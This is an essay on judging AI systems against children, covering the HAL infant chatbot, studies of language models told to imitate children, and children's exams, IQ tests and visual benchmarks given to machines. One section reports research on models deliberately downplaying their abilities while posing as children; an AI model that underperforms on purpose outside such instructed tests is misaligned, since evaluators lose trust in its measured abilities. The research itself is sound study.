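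## HAL: a program tested as a fifteen-month-old child

Turing ended his 1950 paper with advice on how to build a machine that could play the imitation game. He thought it would be easier to simulate a child's mind and then educate it than to program an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to simulate. Teaching the machine would then take about as much work as teaching a child.

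Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes an earlier version of the idea, from 1948, in which a machine has an unfinished program and receives two signals from its teacher. "Pain" cancels a tentative instruction, and "pleasure" makes it permanent. Turing tried to teach such a machine on paper, because he had no suitable computer, and was disappointed by how slowly it learnt. He also saw that a teacher needs more than rewards and punishments, since a child who had to guess the words of a poem, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing it.

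Fifty years after Turing suggested building a child machine, an Israeli company called Artificial Intelligence NV planned to raise a program from infancy to adulthood and test it against the normal abilities of each age. This came close to comparing the machine with real children, which Turing hadn't suggested. The company named the program HAL, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Creating AI*, a 2001 workshop paper by Treister-Goren and Hutchens, announced that HAL had passed the Turing test at the level of a fifteen-month-old. Treister-Goren and Hutchens believed that nobody had seriously pursued Turing's child machine before. That overlooks several people in Proudfoot's account, starting with Anthony Oettinger, whose 1951 "child machine" learnt which shops stocked which goods.

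### How HAL learned

The company's research department wrote the learning algorithms and handed HAL to the training department as a black box. This followed Turing's advice that the teacher should not know the machine's inner workings. Anat Treister-Goren, a neurolinguist, taught HAL by typing to it, sometimes for hours a day.

HAL began with the characters of the keyboard and no words or grammar. It had two statistical models:

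- The first predicted the next symbol from the symbols before it. A program can generate text from such a model by choosing each symbol according to its probability, but the result is language-like nonsense that has little to do with the conversation.
- The second predicted reward. It kept track of which outputs had pleased the trainer, and so favoured replies likely to please her again.

HAL's replies were a compromise between the two. It also built larger symbols out of smaller ones. If "b" and "a" often occurred together, HAL could join them into a single symbol, "ba", and later join that to another symbol. This let it pick up half a dozen words from one page of dialogue. It could also put two symbols into a class, so that what it had learnt about a common word carried over to a rare one. Some of these decisions turned out badly, but each joined symbol or class had exactly two parts, so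 HAL could easily take it apart.

The trainer corrected HAL by editing its replies. If HAL typed "ball night", she could delete "night" and type "park". HAL treated the part she kept as rewarded, the point where her deletion began as punished, and her addition as an example to follow. This is a better teaching method than Turing's two signals because it shows the machine where it went wrong and what it should have said.

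HAL broadly resembles a modern language model, which also learns to predict the next symbol and then adjusts to human approval, but HAL had far less text to learn from. The company kept the details of HAL's algorithms secret, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

HAL's trainers set its targets using measures from research on child language, including vocabulary and mean length of utterance, which is the average number of words, or meaningful parts of words, that a child produces at a time. A child who says "ball" and then "mommy juice" has a mean length of 1.5. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) gives typical ranges of 1 to 2 at age one and 3.75 to 4.5 by age four. One measure isn't enough, because programs develop unevenly. Treister-Goren and Hutchens remark that a conversational program may produce sentences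 as complex as a five-year-old's while using pronouns no better than a nine-month-old.

### One reader and a transcript

An outside psycholinguist read an unedited transcript of HAL talking to its trainer and reported that HAL conversed like a fifteen-month-old. She counted about ten words, nearly all nouns such as "ball", "bunny" and "juice", and a mean utterance length of 1.5. HAL also babbled, turning "ba" into "baba", and imitated words on request.

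She also credited HAL with understanding about 60 words, because it responded relevantly to a trainer who had used at least that many. That estimate is generous. HAL answered "bunny" to "Give bunny the ball", and "ball" to both "say ball" and "give me the ball". A program of a few lines could have given all three answers by repeating a noun from the trainer's last sentence.

This was not a Turing test under any of the usual rules. The psycholinguist asked HAL no questions, was not shown a real child's conversation for comparison, and didn't have to decide whether the speaker was human. The paper calls her "unsuspecting" but also says she knew HAL was a program, without saying when she found out. If she knew before she wrote her report, she was assessing a program's language and had not been fooled. If she found out later, she had presumably taken the speaker for a child because nobody had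 suggested otherwise.

The test would have been harder to pass with a real child for comparison. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a preprint from the San Diego experiments, points out that without a human contestant, a judge can compare the machine only with a mental picture of how people behave. A professional's picture of a fifteen-month-old is better than most people's, but it covers a wide range of normal children, and HAL only had to fall within that range.

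When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it typed "block". In her report, the psycholinguist wrote that the two words sound alike to a child, who hears the "l" as part of the vowel. Despite her expertise, she was treating HAL as a child who could hear. The program handled only typed characters, and the two words share several letters.

News reports and the company's publicity made the result sound stronger than the paper did. The BBC's Joanna Chen (2001), in *Computer babbles like a baby*, wrote that HAL had "fooled experts into believing it was a human", although the paper mentions only one psycholinguist. The publicity described an "Infant Turing Test" in which a user could not tell whether HAL was a human or a computer, but the paper doesn't describe such a user.

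The publicity also gave HAL's age as eighteen months. According to Chen's report, HAL passed the test as a fifteen-month-old, and a language expert who read later transcripts judged that its language had since reached the level of an eighteen-month-old. In the paper's extract from that stage, the trainer proposes a trip to the park and HAL replies "take car bye bye". When she says they need something to eat, HAL first gives an off-topic reply, then offers "bananas" and adds "monkeys eat bananas", which it had retained from an earlier conversation about the zoo.

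By the company's own measure, HAL sounds older than fifteen months in this extract. Its replies average more than two and a half words, whereas Milička and colleagues put the stage of combining two words at about the age of two. The extract may show HAL at its best, and the trainer contributed a lot to it. She chose every topic and found a sensible meaning in most of what HAL typed.

Treister-Goren and Hutchens defend this habit. They suggest "take car bye bye" probably "means" that they should drive to the park, and argue that we interpret people just as freely and should extend the same courtesy to the computer. Turing asked for much the same in his reply to Jefferson. With a toddler, however, we can interpret more than the words, since a child who says "car" may also be pointing at it or pulling us towards the door.

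Proudfoot makes a similar point about Kismet, a robot head with a childlike face. Kismet could move its features into the shape of a smile, and visitors responded to it in baby talk. She argues that the shape was not a smile, because a smile belongs with other behaviour, such as greeting friends but not enemies, and Kismet had very little of that behaviour. She thinks AI researchers themselves are prone to anthropomorphism and that claims to have built "expressive" robots are premature, though she sees no reason why a machine could never smile.

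Proudfoot criticizes robot builders and doesn't mention this HAL, but the criticism applies here too. A child who says "Daddy gone" is talking about someone they know and miss, but HAL had no father and nobody had left the room. Treister-Goren told the BBC that she had tried to call HAL "it" but found this harder as their conversations deepened. Her attachment is understandable, but it made her a poor judge of what HAL meant.

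### What became of the plan

The company expected rapid progress. In March, Techdirt's *Hal Lives! But Talks Like A Baby* (2001) reported that the company hoped to have the program conversing like a five-year-old soon, while admitting that it was not intelligent. In August, Goldin's *Hal! When will you grow up?* (2001) reported that the company aimed to have an adult HAL that could pass the full Turing test within ten years. The company's president, Jack Dunietz, predicted that by 2010 such programs would run switchboards and plan people's schedules.

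The project seems to have reached no later milestone. A blogger who had read about it went looking for news, and *megahal jason hutchens and ai ltd nv* (2010) reports that Hutchens had left in 2001 and that the company's website now offered a chatbot. The blogger considered the chatbot more advanced than the fifteen-month-old HAL but not very different from ELIZA, and found nothing about progress in training infant programs.

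The plan assumed that the steps from infant to adult were about equally difficult, but a program can learn ten nouns without getting any closer to following a story. Still, one company's failure doesn't prove that the method was wrong.

### The case for a ladder of ages

A series of tests at rising ages would still have advantages over a single adult test. Researchers would know that a program was improving if it passed for a three-year-old one year and a four-year-old the next. They would not have to invent the steps, because psychologists have recorded what children usually say and understand at each age. The first steps are also within reach, so builders would have less reason to use the tricks that won Loebner prizes.

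Contributors to an online forum for chatbot builders worked out a better version of the test than HAL's in *Can we design a primary Turing test comparing with children?* (2013). Real children would be the human contestants. A parent would read out the judge's questions and type the child's answers, so the child would not need to read or write. The contest would begin with children of two or three. Once a program had convinced a judge at that age, it would face a four-year-old, then a five-year-old, and so on until it failed. One contributor recalled that the judges at the 2011 Loebner contest in Exeter had made a similar suggestion. Loebner joined the discussion and said he had proposed child contestants in the late 1980s, when his committee was drawing up the rules. The committee rejected the idea and restricted the topics instead.

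This design would give the judge a real child to compare with the machine, but parents are used to working out what small children mean and may tidy up an answer without noticing. An independent typist could reduce the problem by typing exactly what the child says. A two-year-old also can't help the judge, which Turing's human contestant is supposed to do.

### Is there an infant Turing test at all?

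When a science reporter sent him the company's publicity, Harnad (2001), in *Re: Turing Test question*, replied that HAL was newsworthy but had not taken the Turing test. In his view, the test requires a machine to do everything a person can do, "for a lifetime, if necessary", and has no infant version, just as it has no worm or dog version. He also thought HAL would need a robot body, and noted that eighteen-month-olds "are not that good at letter-writing anyway". He accepted that researchers would need to build models of infants on the way to a machine that could pass.

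Whether a comparison with a toddler counts as a child-level Turing test is partly a matter of definition, but that leaves open what passing it would show. If the aim is to find out whether a machine has a mind, it isn't obvious why the machine must be compared with an adult, since toddlers have minds too.

Harnad's joke about letter-writing is the better objection. A text-only test works fairly well for an adult, but it misses almost all of a fifteen-month-old's intelligence, which shows mostly in looking, reaching, pointing and searching for things. Turing wrote in 1948 that learning languages seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement for a machine without a body. Language models have since learnt to converse from text, so he was too pessimistic about adult conversation, but a transcript is still a poor record of what a baby can do.

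An infant's speech is easy to imitate in a transcript. A child who knows ten words and uses them one or two at a time has only 110 possible replies. The judge can ask anything, but a real infant couldn't answer most questions either, so a program can safely ignore them. In the extreme case, a newborn would give no replies at all, so Weizenbaum's typewriter with no computer attached would pass as one.

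Repeating a dodged question may expose an evasive program that poses as an adult, but not one that poses as a young child. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) lists incoherence, failure to respond and odd turn-taking among the ordinary features of children's conversation. Posing as an older child also gives a program some excuse for evasive answers, as it did for Eugene Goostman.

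These objections are much weaker for an older child. A judge can tell a seven-year-old a new story, ask why somebody in it was sad, teach a simple game and then change a rule. A program that could handle all this would need many of the abilities that an adult test is meant to reveal. The child's limited knowledge would even help, because a builder would not have to supply the program with law and medicine. One of the forum contributors made this argument in 2013, saying that children lack knowledge in the same areas as AI but can think as well as adults. Language models have the opposite problem, because they know far more than any child and would have to avoid showing it in the test.

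### Language models that play children

Researchers now regularly ask language models to pose as children, often to test whether chatbots are safe for real children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) prompts a model to play a child aged 7 to 11, write one to three short sentences, sound curious, worried or embarrassed when appropriate, and never mention being an AI. If a model can do this convincingly, passing a child-level test doesn't show that it has only a child's level of ability, because it may be an adult-level system imitating a child.

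Milička and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could imitate someone less capable than themselves. In 1,296 simulated conversations, the model played a child aged one to six talking to a parent. It had to sound the right age and make the mistakes typical of that age. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they know the chocolate is there, while most children from about four realise that Maxi doesn't know this.

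In general, the older the simulated child, the more often it answered correctly and the more complex its language. The models also adjusted their answers to the tasks to suit a child's age when the researchers did not state the age but gave them about a hundred lines of real conversation with the child.

However, GPT-4 often did too well on the chocolate task, even when simulating a one-year-old. One simulated infant answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is convincing baby talk but also the correct answer to a problem that many children two years older get wrong. In another conversation, GPT-4 answered correctly as a two-year-old, then added in brackets that a child of about that age may not yet understand that other people have different beliefs.

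*Agentic Large Language Models* also warns that similar scores are no evidence that children and models solve the problems in the same way, because models need several orders of magnitude more language than children before they show any ability to reason about other people's beliefs. A model has read a great many children's stories, which are full of characters who are deceived or mistaken.

Models find it harder to imitate a child in longer conversations. Liu and Fourtassi compared GPT-4o and Llama 3 with recorded conversations between parents and children aged two to five. When the models wrote single replies to real parents, their words and sentence lengths followed the children's development fairly well. The researchers then had one copy of a model play the child and another play the parent. The "child" began to use longer, more complicated sentences and to echo the "parent" too closely.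 An explicit limit on the length of its replies didn't help. A judge would therefore have a better chance of detecting the imitation after twenty exchanges than after one.

Telling a model its age also does little to limit its abilities. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave eleven models 489 questions from American tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed pupils and models on one scale, on which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

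P(correct) = e^(θ − *b*) / (1 + e^(θ − *b*))

The average pupil has an ability of zero. If 75% of pupils answer a question correctly, its difficulty is about −1.1, and the formula gives the average pupil a 75% chance of answering it correctly. A model that imitated the average fourth-grader well would also have an ability close to zero on the fourth-grade questions. The researchers asked the models to answer as an average pupil would, and some prompts also told them to consider first whether such a pupil would get the question right. The prompts changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in both subjects and all three grades.

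Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, found the same problem with newer models and a wider range of tasks, based on a standard intelligence test for children. They told GPT-5.4 to act as a child of 7, 10, 13 or 16. It got 53% of the available marks as a seven-year-old and 52% as a sixteen-year-old. On a scale where the average for each age is 100, the simulated seven-year-old scored 180 for verbal ability, 180 for memory and 70 for visual reasoning, a profile that hardly any real child would have.

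The researchers then added detailed limits on the model's vocabulary, memory and reasoning steps, based on recordings and writing by real children. GPT-5.4's score now rose with age, from 41% for the youngest group to 50% for the oldest. But even the youngest simulated child repeated every sequence of digits perfectly. Shen and colleagues conclude that models mostly copy surface features of childhood while keeping adult abilities.

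*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) reports evidence more favorable to the models. Those that posed as younger people explored more in a game of repeated choices between two options, as real children do. None of these studies asked a judge to tell a simulated child from a real one in live conversation. Most judges wouldn't measure a child's memory, so a model could fool them without accurately reproducing a child's abilities.

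A judge who knew about these results could do better by reading nine digits aloud once and asking for them backwards, or by setting a new puzzle about who knows where something is. A seven-year-old who never made a mistake would be suspicious. Developers could respond by training a model on children's errors, and the contest would then depend on how well each side knew developmental psychology.

A contest in imitating children would reveal little about a machine's level, as the choice of models in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) shows. With experts' help, the paper selected the model that most convincingly played a child at each of four stages of childhood. It chose GPT-4o for the first and last stages and other models for the two in between. In a series of contests ordered by age, GPT-4o could therefore do well at the youngest and oldest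 stages but worse in the middle, with the same abilities throughout.

HAL had no adult abilities to hide, so if it had passed a properly run test at the fifteen-month level and failed one at the three-year level, the result would have been some evidence of how far it had developed. A language model may fail at the three-year level because it can't do what a three-year-old does or because it can't stop doing more, and the judge's verdict is "machine" in both cases. To find out how much a machine can do, researchers would have to ask it to do its best, which they can't do in a test of imitation.

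## Children's examinations given to machines

A machine taking an ordinary examination does not have to imitate a child or fool a judge, so it can answer as well as it is able. Researchers can compare its score with those of children who answered the same questions. They have done this with school science exams and IQ tests for preschoolers. They have also used puzzles from children's textbooks and experiments first done on babies.

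### Cohen's virtual third-grader

The computer scientist Paul Cohen argued in 2005 that AI needed challenges that follow a child's development. He complained that the Turing test was too difficult to be much use, since few researchers tried to pass it and those who failed learnt little. He compared it to a job interview that ends in a form letter, which doesn't explain why you were rejected. When he asked a Loebner Prize program whether its nose was between its mouth and its eyes, it replied that it couldn't tell him. The reply made it clear that he was talking to a program, but it didn't show the programmer what to fix.

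Cohen wanted tests that were only slightly too hard for current machines and that organisers would make harder every year. His model was robot football, whose organisers hope that robots will beat the human world champions within fifty years, but let the first teams play on a ping-pong table. To test general abilities, he adopted an idea from David Gunning of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build a "virtual third-grader". American third-graders, who are eight or nine years old, can do long division, pick out the main points of a story, explain why plants need light and argue for a longer recess. Teachers already know how to mark such work.

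Cohen also advised researchers to accept poor results as long as the machine attempted everything. Researchers usually divide a problem into parts and perfect those, which produces machines that do one thing superbly. A child does many things badly but is already a complete agent who learns from other people, books and play. Cohen thought a program that gave a poor summary of any children's book would be a better start than one that could analyse only *Romeo and Juliet*.

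Language models developed in roughly this way. They went from writing badly about every subject to writing well about most, without working their way up through the school grades. Models can now do nearly everything on Cohen's third-grade list, although they never went through a stage of resembling a six-year-old.

### ConceptNet takes a preschool IQ test

In 2013, researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago reported that the AI system ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday knowledge from MIT, had the verbal IQ of an average four-year-old. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) gives the full account.

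The test was the verbal part of the WPPSI-III, which psychologists give to children aged four to seven. Its publisher first tried the questions on about 1,700 children. An examiner adds up a child's points on each subtest and uses a table for the child's age to convert the total to a scaled score. The average scaled score at each age is 10, and about two-thirds of children score between 7 and 13. The scores from three subtests are combined into a verbal IQ, which has an average of 100.

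ConceptNet consists of statements that volunteers supplied over the web, such as "a fawn is a deer". Each statement links two concepts through one of about twenty relations. The researchers used a compressed version with about 22,000 concepts. This version starts as a huge table with a row for each concept and a column for each thing that might be true of it. For example, "steering wheel" gets +1 under "is part of a car" and −1 under "is alive". A mathematical technique then replaces this table with a smaller one that keeps the main patterns.

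The program relied on the researchers' scripts to interpret the questions. Given "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the scripts classified it as a why-question and reduced the rest to two concepts, "put sunscreen" and "summer". They then searched the types of statement that could answer "why" for the one most strongly associated with those concepts. The program replied, in effect, that sunscreen is used for a box. It did better when asked why people have refrigerators in their kitchens, answering "store food".

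The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up the examples in this table. The scores come from the real test and compare ConceptNet with children who have just turned four.

| Subtest | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both … | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
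| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet had a verbal IQ of 100 on the standard combination of Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning. The same answers would earn a five-year-old 88 and a seven-year-old 72, because older children get more questions right. ConceptNet's percentile among four-year-olds also depended on the choice of subtests, ranging from the 21st on the least favourable combination to the 79th on the most favourable.

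Ohlsson and colleagues say their result does not show that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. One of their reasons is the huge variation between subtests. A gap of six points between two subtests is unusual in a child. If the subtests have a correlation of 0.6, about one child in forty will have a gap at least that large.

The mistakes are much less like a child's. One made-up item gave three clues: the animal has a mane if it is male, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. A four-year-old might well say "tiger" but probably not "farm". The program answered "refrigerator" when asked where your food goes when you swallow it.

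The program's scores were also less stable than a child's would be. An earlier release of the database scored 19 on Similarities, the highest possible mark, which about one child in 700 would reach. After a minor update added about 5% more concepts, the score fell to 13, which about one child in six would reach. The right answer was usually still among the program's top five, but it ranked first less often.

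### Why the same score can mean less

An IQ test covers a tiny part of what a child can do, but a four-year-old who can say what a house is can usually also draw one, pretend to live in one and go indoors when told. Psychologists know roughly, from other children, what else a child with a given score can do.

Queloz and Beckmann warned against such inferences about language models, and the inferences are even less safe with a database like ConceptNet. ConceptNet can answer "zoo" when asked where to find a penguin, but it couldn't follow a story about one that escaped. The test questions cover nearly everything ConceptNet can do, but only a small part of what a child can do.

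Thomas Evans's program from the 1960s shows the same problem more clearly. According to Ohlsson and colleagues, it solved visual analogies from an IQ test and scored between slightly below the median for ninth-graders and slightly above the median for twelfth-graders, depending on the version. ConceptNet scored like a four-year-old fifty years later because the tests differed, not because AI had regressed from the level of about a seventeen-year-old. Evans had written his program for one type of puzzle, whereas ConceptNet's creators had probably never considered the questions it faced.

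This is also why a broad examination is better evidence than a narrow one. Questions such as "Why do people shake hands?" are harder to answer well with a method that works for nothing else. But breadth only reduces the problem, since even the broadest examination leaves out most of what its designers take for granted in a child.

### Aristo and the science exam

The Allen Institute for AI spent much of the 2010s building Aristo, a program intended to pass school science exams. A typical question is which of these would best separate iron filings from black pepper: a magnet, filter paper, a balance or a voltmeter. In a public contest run by the institute that ended in February 2016, the best entry answered 59% of multiple-choice eighth-grade questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

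In September 2019, the institute announced that Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of New York State's eighth-grade exam, which pupils take at about fourteen. It scored over 83% on the twelfth-grade exam. Much of the improvement came from BERT and similar language models, which had appeared about a year earlier.

The researchers who tested Aristo left out all the questions that had diagrams or required a written answer. A fourteen-year-old who scores 90% has also spent a year in a classroom and probably used a magnet, so a teacher can reasonably expect that the pupil can do the experiment. Aristo had only read about magnets, so "eighth-grade level" described the exam more than the program's abilities. The result was still a real advance in answering questions, and language models have since gone far beyond it.

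### What babies expect

Because infants can't take written tests, psychologists measure where they look. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so an experimenter can show a baby two endings to the same scene and time how long the baby looks at each.

In 2018 DARPA began the Machine Common Sense programme, which Gunning ran. One of its aims was to build machines that matched the common sense of an eighteen-month-old. The programme paid for a benchmark adapted from experiments on infants. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses short films of simple shapes moving around a grid to test whether a machine predicts that the shapes will behave as if they had goals, for example by preferring one object to another or taking an efficient route.

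The item on preferences works like this:

1. In eight films, a shape moves to one of two objects. The objects stay in roughly the same places throughout.
2. The two objects then swap places.
3. In one ending, the shape goes to the same object as before, in its new place. In the other, it goes to the old place, where it now finds the other object.

The second ending looks more like the earlier films, but an observer who thinks the shape wants a particular object should find it more surprising. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed babies of five and nine months a hand that kept reaching for a ball on the left instead of a bear. After the toys changed places, the babies looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear.

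A machine has no gaze to measure, so Gandhi and colleagues had it predict what would happen next at each moment and used its largest prediction error as the measure of surprise. The machine got an item right if this error was larger for the unexpected ending than for the expected one. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

Three trained neural networks scored 26%, 48% and 48%. The network that scored 26% had wrongly learnt that the shape preferred a particular place. The other two mostly predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object.

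Another item involved a key that removes a barrier. The networks scored about 99% when there was no barrier and the shape should have gone straight to its goal, but only 47% to 63% when a barrier was in the way and the shape had to fetch the key first. They seem to have learnt that shapes head straight for objects, which is correct for some of the films. Their average across the whole task was between 67% and 80%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding of what a key is for.

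The training set contained 28,000 practice episodes, whereas Gandhi and colleagues expected babies to need only the eight introductory films. The comparison isn't quite fair, because babies have already spent months watching people reach for things. The researchers also hadn't yet tested babies on these films, whose shapes have no eyes, faces or voices.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) takes a different approach. Its model is built to assume that agents have goals and preferences, and it uses the introductory films to infer what a particular agent wants. Some psychologists think babies are born with this assumption, so the machine could still be like a baby in this respect, even though it was given the idea that the benchmark is meant to detect. The more serious limitation is that such a model can do nothing else that a baby does.

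### Learning a language as the test

Most examinations measure what a machine knows. In *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Park (2020) proposes testing whether a machine can learn a language as an infant does. Turing had considered teaching a machine English by pointing at things and naming them, but he did not propose this as a test.

Park thinks human intelligence is distinctive because people can learn from one another's experiences through words. One person might discover that cola tastes good by drinking it, while another only hears this from a friend. If the second person then treats cola as the first does, they have learned from words what the first learned from experience. Dolphins would learn less from another dolphin's warning that there is a shark over the reef, because they already avoid sharks and would find out only where this one is.

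In Park's test, a machine with no language lives among speakers who do not give it programmed rewards for correct answers. If it acquires even part of the language, it has the capability for human-level AI. Raising a robot at home would be slow and expensive, so Park's group has been building a simulated nursery that covers development from before birth to twelve months. The simulated baby has a thirst sensor and cries when thirsty. A simulated mother brings a drink and says "Water!" The baby should learn to associate the word with the sight of water, the act of drinking and relief from thirst.

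Park supports the test with a proof by induction. If a machine can learn one new description without relying on earlier language, it can learn another, and so on until it can describe any experience. But a proof by induction has to show that each step makes the next one possible, and Park assumes this. HAL learnt about ten words and never got near adult conversation. Some dogs know the names of hundreds of toys but can't hold a conversation. A machine that learnt "water" in the nursery would be interesting, but it could easily stop there.

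Language models raise the opposite difficulty. They have acquired a language, and if you tell one that a command will delete your files, it can avoid that command without having tried it. This is close to what Park meant by learning from somebody else's experience. But Park objects to training on text alone because it doesn't connect words with senses and actions, so under his rules the models learnt in the wrong environment. A machine could therefore fail the test because of how it learnt rather than because of anything it can't do.

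In the BabyLM competition, entrants train small language models on no more than 100 million words, which is closer to what a child hears while growing up than a large model's training text is. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) uses this setting to test how much pointing at things helps in learning words. It compares ordinary small models with ones whose starting values for words come partly from pictures. The pictures helped a model learn that bananas are yellow and raised its accuracy on questions about numbers by about 6.5 percentage points. They gave no advantage on social knowledge, which is unsurprising because social concepts such as promises are hard to point at.

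### BabyVision

In January 2026, models that could answer university-level questions did worse than three-year-olds on some visual puzzles. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 questions based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one question, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the test-taker must match each item to its bin. Others ask for the odd one out among nearly identical pictures or the number of blocks in a pile. Despite the benchmark's name, some questions are too hard for babies, such as how a flat pattern would fold into a cube.

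The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7% of the questions right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, and sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. On counting blocks, the best model scored 20.5% and the adults 100%. Gemini tried to solve the bin puzzle by describing the path of each line in words, and switched to the wrong line where two crossed. The researchers think this is typical. People follow a line by looking at it, whereas the models turn the picture into a description and lose details in the process.

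The children took a shorter version with 20 questions. They all came from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, and each group had a 45-minute lesson to finish. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. On a 20-question test, that is only four questions, so a few different puzzles could have changed its apparent age by years.

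These scores soon went out of date. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, a later Chinese model, reports a score of 85.7%, and the highest score in the same table is 90.5%. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models could use Python, presumably to enlarge or measure parts of a picture. A six-year-old working by eye doesn't have this help. The difference doesn't matter if the goal is a machine that can sort parts in a factory, but it matters a good deal if the goal is to find out whether a machine sees as a child does.

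Some of the original failures also had little to do with reasoning. *ResVision* (2026) changed how pictures were resized and inspected. Averaged over four models, accuracy at telling similar pictures apart rose from 42% to 78%, apparently because the models could now make out the details. Accuracy at following lines and paths rose only from 40% to 51%, so better pictures were not enough for those tasks.

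### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November on questions that people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Google researchers wrote the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* in 2026 to be simple for people, and kept only those that at least one leading model had got wrong. They took none from examinations for children, and their human volunteers were not children. The results therefore can't place a machine at any age. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) comes closer to doing that, because it compares models with children on cognitive tasks. But *Humanity's First Exam* can test an assumption behind talk of a child's level, which is that a machine able to do hard things can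 be relied on to do easy ones.

The 544 questions form 136 groups of four very similar versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. For the stricter score, a model had to answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models' stricter scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

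A model that answered correctly 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get through a group of 16 answers without error only 61% of the time. The real models did much better because they tended to get the same few questions wrong repeatedly and the rest right every time.

People may be no more reliable than the models. The volunteers, who had no calculators or other tools, answered 90.8% of the final questions correctly on their one try. The best models scored higher, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three in four people could answer. Nobody asked the volunteers the same question 16 times, but they probably would have made careless mistakes too, as many people do when they count the capital letters in a sentence.

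Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less on visual questions than on others. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high effort instead of low, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the models either accepted a false premise or fell back on something familiar, such as the textbook solution to a riddle whose wording the researchers had changed.

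### Is "child level" a point on one scale?

Kelly and colleagues contrast these mistakes with AI's work in mathematics that autumn. They mention OpenAI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the original hypothesis since 1859, and AI helped to prove it in the same month that the best models were still miscounting objects in pictures.

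For children, it makes reasonable sense to speak of a level, because an eight-year-old can do almost everything a four-year-old can, and most children find the same questions hard. This allowed Srivatsa and colleagues to put pupils on a single scale of ability, on which a question that is harder than another for a weak pupil is also harder for a strong one. A single number can then summarize anyone's ability.

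The same scale would work for machines only if the questions that are hard for people were also hard for machines. Kelly and colleagues found nearly the reverse. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models scored 98% and 83% respectively. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and machine accuracy was −0.64. If each question must have the same difficulty for people and machines, no single number for a machine's ability can fit that pattern.

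Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers chose their questions, since they required at least one model to get each question wrong. Where models seldom fail, as in deduction, they probably needed longer or more fiddly questions, which more people would have got wrong too. But the reversal doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Chen, Xie and colleagues describe no such filter for *BabyVision*, and the models they tested could do advanced mathematics but couldn't count blocks.

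Averaging a machine's results to give it an age can hide large differences between its abilities. ConceptNet's verbal IQ of 100 was such an average, and it hid the program's failure to answer questions about why people do things. If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis but lost track of a line in a puzzle, averaging would place it around the level of a clever undergraduate, which would not describe its performance on either task.

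Another possibility is to go by the weakest result, so that a machine reaches the level of a six-year-old only when it can do everything a six-year-old can. This standard is at least clear, and it doesn't require all abilities to lie on one scale. A machine could meet it even if its abilities varied widely above that level. The best models may be fairly close on short questions on a screen. But a six-year-old can also tie a knot and find the bathroom in a strange house, and none of these examinations tests such abilities, though Harnad's Total Turing Test would.

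Naming the task is usually more useful than assigning the machine an age. If a system is described as "counts objects in a cluttered picture as accurately as a six-year-old, with the help of Python", a buyer knows what to expect and a developer knows what to work on. Cohen wanted tests that would show researchers what to fix, and *BabyVision* did this fairly well. It separated following a line from telling similar pictures apart, and later work improved performance on the second much more than on the first.
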